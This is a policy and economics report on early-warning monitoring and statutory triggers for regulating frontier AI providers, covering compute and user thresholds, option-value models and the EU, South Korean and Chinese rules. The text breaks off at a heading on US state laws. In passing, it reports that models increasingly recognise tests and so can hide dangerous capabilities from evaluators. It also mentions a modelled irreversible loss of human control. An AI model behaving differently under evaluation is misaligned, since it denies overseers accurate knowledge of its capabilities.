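# Early-warning monitoring and statutory triggers for regulating frontier AI providers

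## What watch-then-act regulation is and why AI providers raise the question

In watch-then-act regulation, a public authority monitors an activity and imposes duties on the companies behind it only after a signal appears. The signal is usually a number set in law in advance. For example, banks above a certain size face heavier supervision under US law, as do online platforms above a certain number of users under EU law. Some governments now apply this approach to AI providers, the companies that make AI models, or services built on them, available to users.

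AI providers raise the question because their products can spread faster than legislatures and agencies usually work. A chatbot can gain tens of millions of users within months. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people, most of humanity, still do not use generative AI at all.

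A regulator facing a new chatbot that grows this fast can impose duties at launch, when the service has few users and nobody yet knows what harm it does. It can wait until the service crosses a threshold, a measured level at which legal duties take effect. Or it can wait for harm and then take action against the company under general law. Legislators can also combine these approaches. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts baseline duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers whose models pose "systemic risk" under the Act.

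### The parts of a trigger regime

A statutory trigger is a condition written into law that brings duties or powers into force once a company meets it. A regime built on one has six parts, any of which can fail while the rest work as intended: a signal, a measurement, a threshold, a decision, a set of duties and a period for compliance.

The signal fails when it stops tracking the risk. The standard example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how early rules relied on the compute for pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and on "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses while it produces an answer. *Beyond Training*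 (2026) compares the existing compute regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to test-time compute. A regulator could therefore measure training compute accurately and still rank models incorrectly by risk.

User counts and compute figures are also hard to verify. ChatGPT's user count identifies logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts or two devices can be counted twice, according to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI staff and academic researchers cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Counts can be too low when software firms build on a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, because one API customer may represent thousands of people (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*). *Hardware-Level Governance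 of AI Compute* (2026) finds no regime with an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

Even a well-measured quantity needs a sensible threshold, and a threshold fixed in law becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that compute for frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest run grows sixteenfold in two years, and a threshold that only one or two models exceeded at first comes to cover many more, though nobody decided that it should. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because a developer can get the same capability from less compute and a model that deserves scrutiny can then fall below the threshold.

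Someone must then decide whether a company has crossed the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier New York AI law that left companies to determine for themselves whether it covered them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which most companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether a given company was breaking the law or fell outside it.

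The duties may also address a different risk from the one that triggers them. Röttger and colleagues considered what would happen if the EU classed a model as a systemic risk because it had many users. They examined the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The four risks the draft singled out all came from advanced capability, and some of its duties, such as protecting the model's files from theft, do little about the effects of mass use. The researchers judged most of the other duties general enough to suit such a model.

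The compliance period comes last and creates regulatory lag, the time between a service crossing a threshold and the duties applying. Overshoot is the service's size when the duties apply, divided by the threshold, and it depends on how fast the service grows during the lag. Suppose a law had set a threshold of 500 million weekly users and allowed six months to comply. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 800 million in October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, so the overshoot would have been about 1.6. With a threshold of 800 million and the same compliance period, the overshoot would have been much smaller, since CTV News reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, nearly five months later.

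### Four kinds of threshold

The thresholds that legislators use or propose for AI are mostly based on users, training compute, revenue or harm. Bommasani and colleagues suggest comparing these quantities by when the number first exists, how easily people can agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

Developers estimate training compute for budgeting before training starts, so they can prepare and the law can attach duties to the training itself. A compute threshold also confines the burden to a handful of firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends it on this ground, noting that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But compute is a weak guide to risk because it does not reflect how a company distributes the model or who adopts it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators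 who use it at all should use it as an easy first filter.

User numbers exist only after a model is released, which is too late for any duty about how a company trains it. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model. They exclude people who read an AI-written article or scroll through an AI-sorted feed, since otherwise nearly every internet user would count. Only the provider can produce this number with any accuracy. Downloads and search traffic measure popularity, and survey respondents often do not know which model they have used, let alone which version. Under the proposal, providers would therefore report their user numbers monthly, with an exemption for those that serve few people. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users within the Union, which is the basis for ChatGPT's designation under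 the Act.

Accountants already measure revenue, and a revenue threshold spares small firms. Such exemptions are routine outside AI. The US Fair Labor Standards Act, for example, exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues are wary of generic measures of company size. A small company can build a hugely influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI could fall within the rules because of its other business.

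A harm threshold is tied directly to the harm the law is ultimately meant to prevent, but it is the last kind of trigger to take effect. It also needs a working reporting system that defines what counts as an incident and obliges somebody to report it. Experience elsewhere is discouraging, since reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines has been patchy even where the law requires it.

These four quantities are all imperfect proxies for capability. Brundage and colleagues would prefer to look at what systems can do, but they grant that proxies are easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for companies. Laws use them mainly for these reasons.

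### Automatic triggers, discretion and enforcement after the fact

An automatic trigger takes effect when a measurement crosses a set threshold, while a discretionary trigger requires an official's decision. The EU's AI Act has both. It presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, and it lets the European Commission designate a model below that level on other grounds, including its number of business users and end users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria don't capture. Discretion can also help companies. Brundage and colleagues discuss letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions to firms that a crude threshold has covered by mistake. But discretion requires an official with good information and the will to use it, and a company can dispute a judgment for longer than it can dispute a number.

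In both cases the company can read the rules before they bind it. In enforcement after the fact, an authority instead applies general law, such as consumer protection, to conduct that has already happened. Bommasani and colleagues regard such existing powers as a clear way to deal with harms that incident reports reveal, and one that may not need a statute specific to AI. By the time an authority acts, however, somebody has usually suffered the harm.

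Watching also takes some legal groundwork because user logs and training records are private. A regulator sees them only if the company volunteers them or the regulator has an information power, which is a legal power to compel a company to hand over data or documents. For this reason, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counts registration and reporting requirements among the basic building blocks of any regime. A government that wants to delay heavier duties still has to impose these lighter ones early or rely on what companies choose to publish.

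### Risk from wide use and risk from capability

User counts and compute figures indicate different dangers. Compute thresholds are aimed at frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Precise definitions vary. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Brundage and colleagues define it as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. This newer definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require anyone to establish first that a model is dangerous. Both definitions exclude narrow systems, even those that are dangerous within their own field.

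The worry about frontier models is that they could enable harms such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A few malicious users may be enough to cause them. Experts disagree about how likely these harms are and how bad they would be.

Röttger and colleagues describe a different mechanism for the risk from wide use. A chat assistant influences what its users read and how subjects are framed for them. One conversation has only a slight effect, but if the model has a consistent slant, these effects can add up across millions of users to a shift in what a society believes. For example, a model might produce arguments against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up, or gender stereotypes whenever someone asks for a story. This can happen without misuse, and the model does not have to be especially capable. Röttger and colleagues think that wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe,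 but that its risks are "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from the scale of use, not from any measured change in public opinion, so their claim that an effect exists is more secure than any claim about its size.

A threshold on one quantity can therefore miss the other risk entirely. A modest, cheaply trained model in a popular app may have hundreds of millions of users yet fall far below any compute threshold. A developer's staff may work every day with its most powerful model while nobody outside the company uses it, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use. The two thresholds can even apply to different companies, because a compute threshold covers whoever trained the model and a user threshold covers whoever offers it to the public. These are often different firms when the model is open, meaning that anyone can download and run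 its files.

### The arguments over waiting

The simplest argument for waiting is the burden of regulation. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing but acknowledge that small startups without the capacity for even a light audit might give up on launching a product. A second worry is that early rules will be bad ones. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, warns that strict and broad rules could deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce global risk. It also argues against doing nothing, on the grounds that this would leave citizens exposed to harm with few tools to defend themselves. A third reason to wait is the hope of better evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which takes no side on policy, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly but evidence about risks comes in slowly.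 A government that acts early may therefore entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable.

Anderljung and colleagues argue against waiting because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, can go unnoticed, and are hard to contain once a model is out. If the warning signal arrives after copies of a model have spread, the duties it triggers can do little to prevent harm. They also warn that overregulation could stifle innovation. Lock-in is another objection to waiting. Bommasani and colleagues argue that early design choices in a technology persist just as early laws do, and they cite the history of the internet as evidence that such choices are hard to reverse. A legislature that waits therefore loses some options, because companies keep making design decisions in the meantime.

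Some harm may never produce a signal. The gradual influence that Röttger and colleagues describe is a continuing, widespread harm with no single event to report, so a regulator who waits for an incident will never act on it.

The harm from waiting therefore depends on the risk. Waiting to regulate frontier capability carries an uncertain chance of a severe and perhaps irreversible loss, while the harm from mass use is probably smaller but accrues every day. Waiting is expected to yield better information, but this isn't automatic. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They also report that there is still limited systematic data on how common several well-documented harms are, such as AI-assisted fraud. To fix either problem, somebody has to collect evidence while the regulator waits,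 and the companies hold most of it.

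## What economic theory says about waiting before regulating

If a regulatory decision is hard to undo and better information is on its way, keeping the decision open has value. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible commitment.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

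*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea that making an irreversible choice now gives up the chance to learn more first. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Because a planner can build the road later but cannot bring back the forests, waiting leaves time to learn how much people will value them. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even when they are indifferent to risk.

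The planner in Paris could wait and leave the forest as it was, but AI continues to spread while a regulator waits. The argument therefore favours waiting if a bad rule would be hard to repeal and the technology's harm easy to reverse, and early action if the harm would be permanent and the rule easy to lift.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) combines a reason to wait and a reason to act in one model. If a law makes power stations install scrubbers, the money spent on them can't be recovered, which favors waiting. Pollution that stays in the air for centuries favors acting. In one numerical example, society can end emissions of an accumulating pollutant by committing to a cost of $4 billion. It should do so once the stock reaches 6.74 million tons if the pollutant never breaks down, or 13.05 million tons if 2% of it breaks down each year. More uncertainty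 about how the stock will evolve raises both thresholds, to 16.21 and 25.75 million tons when the random fluctuations are four times as large.

Uncertainty favours delay in Pindyck's model because adopting the policy commits society to all of its future costs at once, while a short delay adds only a little pollution. Pindyck concedes that treating every cost as unrecoverable may be extreme. Neither reason for delay fits AI well. A company can stop filing reports the day after a legislature repeals a reporting duty, and a service whose users double every few months changes a great deal during a short delay.

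The original results covered all-or-nothing choices with linear benefits, but regulation comes in degrees. Later economists found apparent exceptions when they relaxed these assumptions. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the effect holds widely and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. In their version, the more a decision-maker expects to learn, the more flexibility the first choice should preserve for later ones.

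A regulator also has to be able to use what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when firms should adopt AI, takes from earlier work on investment the condition that waiting is an option only for someone who has a credible right to act later and a real decision to make then. An agency that has no legal powers, and is unlikely to get any from the legislature, does not meet this condition, so for it waiting is the same as not regulating.

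### A two-period example

Suppose a technology has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, and the harm would be 100 if nobody regulated it. A rule adopted now costs 10 and prevents all of the harm. A regulator who waits a year will learn whether the technology is harmful. The rule will still cost 10 then, but it will prevent only a fraction r of the harm, because some will have already happened or become permanent.

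Acting now costs 10 for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the technology turns out to be harmless, which has a probability of 0.8. If it is harmful, the regulator pays 10 for the rule and society bears the remaining harm of 100(1 - r), where r is the share of the harm that late action can still avert. The average cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × [10 + 100(1 - r)], or 2 + 20(1 - r). This is less than 10, making waiting the better choice, only if r exceeds 0.6.

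The cut-off moves a long way when a single assumption changes:

| Change to the example | Waiting is better only if r exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| The harm is 1,000 | 0.96 |
| The probability of harm is 0.5 | 0.90 |
| The rule costs 20, early or late | 0.20 |
| The early rule prevents only 80% of the harm | 0.40 |
| Repeal recovers half the cost of an early rule if the technology is harmless | 0.80 |
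| A warning appears in only 80% of harmful cases | 0.73 |

The case for waiting is stronger if an early rule would be clumsy, as critics of premature regulation argue, and weaker if the legislature could easily repeal it. If repeal recovered the rule's whole cost, waiting would never be better than acting now. If a regulator who waits would act only on a warning, and warnings appear in fewer than about 56% of harmful cases, acting now is better even if late action could undo all the harm. Delay also gains nothing if a year of waiting brings no information.

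Whether to wait before regulating depends largely on whether we learn about the risk faster than the harm develops. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for climate policy. Waiting can be optimal when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of rapid tipping favour early action.

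### How far a service outgrows its threshold

Suppose a service has T users when it crosses a threshold, and the number doubles every d months. If the duties apply after a regulatory lag of L months, the service will have T × 2<sup>L/d</sup> users by then, so the overshoot is a factor of 2<sup>L/d</sup>.

With a threshold of 10 million users, a doubling time of 6 months and a lag of 18 months, a service doubles three times and has 80 million users when the duties apply. For the duties to apply at 10 million, legislators would have to set the trigger at one-eighth of that, or 1.25 million. With a lag of 9 months, the service would have 2.8 times the threshold number of users when the duties apply, instead of 8 times. If the service doubled every 3 months, an 18-month lag would let it reach 64 times the threshold.

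The method of counting users can add to the lag. If the law uses an average over the previous six months, a service that doubles every six months already has about 1.4 times the threshold number of users when its average reaches the threshold. In the example, it would have about 110 million users by the time the duties applied.

Overshoot also affects how much harm a late rule can avert. Suppose the harm is the same for every user, cannot be undone, and falls only on people who join before the duties apply. If the service eventually has 100 million users and the duties apply at 80 million, the rule can protect only the remaining 20 million, so r is 0.2, far below the 0.6 that would justify waiting. If the duties apply at 10 million, r is 0.9. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues more generally that when a risk spreads exponentially, the downsides of delay often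 multiply while those of early intervention often only add up.

Every service's growth eventually slows, as ChatGPT's did in the winter of 2025–26, and the formula then overstates the overshoot. Slower growth also makes a low trigger wasteful, because many services that reach 1.25 million users will never come near 10 million.

### Models of AI adoption

The two-period example assumes that information will arrive. Several economists have modeled a planner who chooses how fast AI spreads while learning about its dangers. They disagree mainly about where the information comes from.

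*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. The planner becomes more optimistic with each year without a disaster, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

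One illustrative model assumes a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before the disaster if there is one, and that half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A better technology should thus spread more slowly, because the model makes damage proportional to the technology's capability. A faster-improving technology therefore does more harm when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little when future gains are so large. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

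Firms bear only part of the damage a new technology may cause, so they adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes on use that vary by sector. If that is impractical, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. They caution that their conclusions depend on the assumptions they made.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner can learn whether a technology is harmful without anyone adopting it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) uses a two-period model in which harm shows up only through use, and wider adoption makes it more likely to show up. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 per period and has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 4 per period. Adopting it for one period alone brings an expected loss of 0.2. But if everyone adopts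 it in the first period, the planner finds out whether it is harmful and can drop it if so. The expected gain in the second period is then 0.7, which outweighs the first-period loss.

This case for speed holds only if people can stop using the technology. Gans finds that if they can't, an optimistic planner should slow down, while a pessimistic planner who would otherwise have blocked the technology may still allow a little adoption to learn from it. His newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) accordingly recommends small-scale experiments over a pause. In a separate model, Gans finds that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios.

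Whether slow adoption is wise therefore depends partly on which harms researchers can find before release. Gans argues that laboratory tests can reveal a product's direct effects but may miss what happens when millions of people adjust their behaviour to it. Tests may show that students cheat with a chatbot, for example, without showing how schools eventually respond. This suggests that testing should reveal more about risks from a model's capabilities, while observing real use should reveal more about risks from wide use. Neither method is dependable, because tests are less informative when models can recognise them, and a regulator with no access to usage data can learn little from real use.

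In both models, an uneventful period also counts as evidence that the risk is lower. This inference is reasonable for a disaster that everyone would notice, but a gradual shift in what people believe produces no event. A planner who followed either model would therefore become steadily more confident of safety while the harm accumulated.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They assume that a company's expansion cannot be reversed, that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and that it is more willing to take risks than society is. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how far its interests differ from the public's. The policy with the best worst-case result is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts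 as evidence comes in. The company may go slower than the cap. If a company this willing to take risks does so, its private information is probably bad, and society gains from its restraint. Among the policies with this worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. In the overshoot formula, it lengthens the doubling time d, whereas most reforms of trigger laws try to shorten the lag L.

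Learning is one reason to go slowly, and avoiding too much disruption at once is another. In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), society has a limited capacity to absorb the disruption from adopting a technology, and instant adoption causes all of it immediately. At least one slower pace is better than instant adoption if the technology's gains are below a certain level, but no slower pace is better if they are above it.

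The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a pause in frontier development during which the freed computing power goes to safety research. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If safety research stays equally productive and its results keep their value, a 12-month pause works best when it starts immediately. Waiting helps slightly if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. In that case, starting at the best moment, about nine months in, reduces the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for starting immediately. If the regulator has also promised a cap on monthly risk, a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach. The paper takes its 75% chance of catastrophe without a pause from the judgments of the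 AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between start dates is more informative than the absolute figures.

### Collingridge's dilemma and market tipping

In these models, the planner chooses a pace from the beginning. Real regulators usually start later and face a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. In terms of the two-period example, information improves with time while r falls.

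In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply the dilemma to AI and propose building the capacity to govern AI now, before anyone knows which rules will be needed. The two sides of the dilemma may not be equally hard, however. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who argues that the difficulty of controlling AI systems once they exist does not make it harder to direct their development in advance.

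Network effects are one reason why r can fall suddenly. A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Suppose that users value a messaging app at its quality plus ten times its market share. If the leading app has 55% of the market and its rival 45%, the rival needs a quality advantage of more than 1 to attract users. If the leader has 80%, the rival needs more than 6. At some point ordinary improvements no longer close the gap and the market "tips" to one company. A small intervention would have kept the market competitive before then, but only a drastic one will restore competition afterwards. Authorities' decisions to allow Facebook to buy Instagram and WhatsApp, which looked minor at the time, are the usual examples.

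This applies less clearly to chatbots, which are useful even to someone whose friends don't have one. Weaker forms of the effect may still exist, since software firms have reason to build for the most popular model and users may not want to leave their saved conversations behind. Gans points to another kind of lock-in, in the design of the technology itself. Military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, and the industry kept using them although others might have been safer or more efficient. If AI developers converge on one design and it proves harmful, regulators may have no developed alternative to steer them towards, so Gans favours public funding for neglected approaches.

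Opponents of early rules reply that the rules can help a market tip, because compliance has fixed costs that large companies spread over more customers. A $2 million annual obligation costs 2 cents per user for a service with 100 million users and $1.60 per user for one with 1.25 million. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulation aimed at bottlenecks in AI development could concentrate the industry and give companies opportunities to bend the regulator's decisions to their own interests. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that detailed mandates for a new technology can lock early assumptions into law.

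A high threshold partly addresses this objection by exempting small firms, but the overshoot formula gives a low trigger for a fast-growing service. The conflict is greatest if all the duties start at once. A law could instead require a user count and basic documents at 1.25 million users, and audits only at 10 million. The early duties would then cost small firms little, and the regulator could prepare for audits while the service was still growing.

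### Gaming and limited capacity

In most of these models, the regulator has an accurate measurement that the company cannot manipulate. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company has private knowledge about the technology's risks, but that the regulator sees how far it has scaled up and the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite. They leave monitoring and enforcement as open questions.

A company near a threshold has reason to keep its reported numbers below it, for example by dividing a service into several products or choosing a favourable definition of a user. Even crude manipulation can matter when growth is fast. A service that reports half its true number of users crosses the threshold one doubling time late, which doubles the overshoot. In the earlier example, it would have 160 million users when the duties applied.

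Compute rules have a similar weakness. Li Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each of six pacing rules. For a cap on risk, the regulator would have to observe the risk itself, and for a minimum share of computing power for safety research, the list includes how the company classifies its work. The classification matters because the same research can advance both safety and capability. In the paper's main scenario, a risk cap that uses up a year of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points. If safety research also advances capability at a fifth of the rate of dedicated capability research, the same kind of cap raises the probability by 23.9 points. A company that relabelled capability research as safety research could create a similar problem.

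In these models, the regulator also has unlimited skill and time. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal tax requires an estimate of the potential damage in every sector, and an adaptive speed limit requires someone to revise the cap whenever the evidence changes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that governments are well placed for such work, including that public debt makes ambitious new agencies hard to fund. An understaffed agency takes longer to confirm that a company has crossed a threshold, which lengthens the lag L. If many services grow quickly at once, many postponed decisions could also come due in the same year.

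Waiting also does not prepare an agency for those decisions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* distinguishes between a firm that waits for better AI and one that runs a pilot in the meantime. Both firms can still decide later, but only the one running a pilot learns how to use the technology. By analogy, an agency that had already audited a few companies would act on a warning more quickly than one that had only watched.

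## The legal thresholds AI providers face

The EU, South Korea, China and three US states have written triggers into their AI laws, but they use different measures. The EU uses training compute, and California and New York also consider the developer's revenue. South Korea uses revenue, user numbers and compute for separate purposes, and China uses the number of users of one kind of chatbot. In almost every case, the company takes the measurements itself.

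| Law | Quantity | Level | Who measures | Automatic? | What follows | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption | Training compute of a model | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Provider | Yes, but the provider can contest it | Evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | Notice within two weeks, no separate grace period |
| EU AI Act, designation | Capabilities or impact, including user numbers | No fixed level | European Commission | No | The same duties | After the decision |
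| South Korea, representative | Revenue or users of a foreign company | KRW 1 trillion in total revenue, KRW 10 billion in AI revenue, or 1 million daily users | Company | Yes | A representative in Korea | Based on the previous year; most fines deferred in 2026 |
| South Korea, safety | Training compute and other criteria | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Company | Partly | Risk management, reports to the ministry | Most fines deferred in 2026 |
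| China, human-like services | Users of a service | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | Provider | Yes | A second safety assessment | On reaching the threshold |
| California SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million a year | Developer | Yes | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Revenue of a frontier developer | $500 million a year | Developer | Yes | Published safety framework, incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |
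| Illinois SB 315 | Size of a frontier developer | "Large" developers | Developer | Yes | Annual independent audits | In force from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

### Two routes into the EU's stricter tier

The EU's legal test for systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities, and training compute serves only as evidence of them. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official text as of 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

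Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can contest the result by arguing in its notice that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model keeps its status if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. According to *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a provider can also argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute. The guide adds that the Commission accepts compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

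According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and guard against theft and misuse. Neither article gives a provider extra time after classification. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, but companies had until 2 August 2026 to comply.

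The second route is designation by the Commission, which requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above the compute threshold. Two of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act concern users. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The other criterion is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

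A popular model can easily reach 10,000 business users, but doing so doesn't bring any duties into force. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria, which also include the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model trained with relatively little compute could therefore gain 100 million users in Europe without triggering anything under the Act until officials decided to act. The provider could then ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

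The Commission has not made this route a priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February 2026 that listed work on the systemic-risk criteria as "de-prioritised", though action that year may still be possible. The EU can therefore still choose whether to respond to the risk from wide use.

### South Korea's separate thresholds

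South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses company size to decide which foreign providers must have someone in the country whom the government can contact. The duty applies to companies without an address or office in Korea. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists three tests, any one of which is enough:

- total revenue of at least KRW 1 trillion (about $662 million) in the previous year;
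- revenue from AI services of at least KRW 10 billion (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend a service or correct a violation. The representative is legally responsible for answering government inquiries and handling safety reports, according to the law firm Cooley.

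The AI revenue test is much easier to meet than the other two. About 27,500 customers paying $20 a month would generate $6.6 million in a year. A paid service will usually meet this test long before it has a million daily users, while a free one may meet the user test first.

The user test has a built-in delay because it covers only one quarter of each year. Suppose a service narrowly misses the threshold in December and its users double every six months. When the test next applies, a year later, the service will have about 4.7 million daily users. This overshoot matters little because the duty is so light, but it would matter more if the same test triggered audits or limits on what the service could do.

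The second Korean threshold concerns safety. Cooley describes a ministry notice that covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU figure. The International Trade Administration lists two further criteria, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Operators may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report the results to the ministry. If a system must meet all the criteria, the compute figure works as a first filter, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

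The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. The maximum administrative fine is KRW 30 million, or about $21,000. For a company that meets the total revenue test, that is around 0.003% of annual revenue, so the ministry's power to suspend an unsafe service is the more serious threat.

### China's baseline duties and second assessment

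China's user thresholds are the lowest in the table and apply to a narrow class of services. The Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI companions, virtual partners and other AI that simulates a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. It is less clear whether they cover a general chatbot that some people use for company.

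Most of the duties apply from the first user. Before launch, the provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The provider must not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. If a user appears to be contemplating suicide, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. App stores must check that the provider has completed the assessment before they list the app.

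The provider must carry out another assessment when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Major technical changes and risks to national security or the public interest also require a new assessment, whatever the size of the service.

The Measures combine baseline duties with a trigger because assessments before launch and at 100,000 monthly users can draw on different evidence. The reports must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they spend on the service and how the provider responds to users in extreme situations. Before launch, a company can describe only its plans and expectations for most of this, but by 100,000 monthly users it has records. Gans's argument that some harms appear only in use supports the second assessment, while the baseline duties address harms that regulators already expect, such as emotional dependency.

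The baseline also makes the trigger easier to enforce. The regulator already has a file on the company when the service reaches the threshold, and the app store has checked that it exists. A late second assessment does less harm than a late first one because the protections for minors and for users in danger already apply. This strengthens the case for leaving heavier scrutiny until later.

The combination still has gaps. Providers report their own user numbers, and the Measures set no higher threshold, such as 10 million users, although the provincial office reviews the reports in writing every year. Fines start at about $1,500 and reach about $30,000 when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. As in South Korea, the stronger sanctions are orders to stop registering new users or to close the service. The regime is new, so nobody knows yet whether the second assessments will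 reveal problems that the first ones missed.

### US state laws and the federal bills

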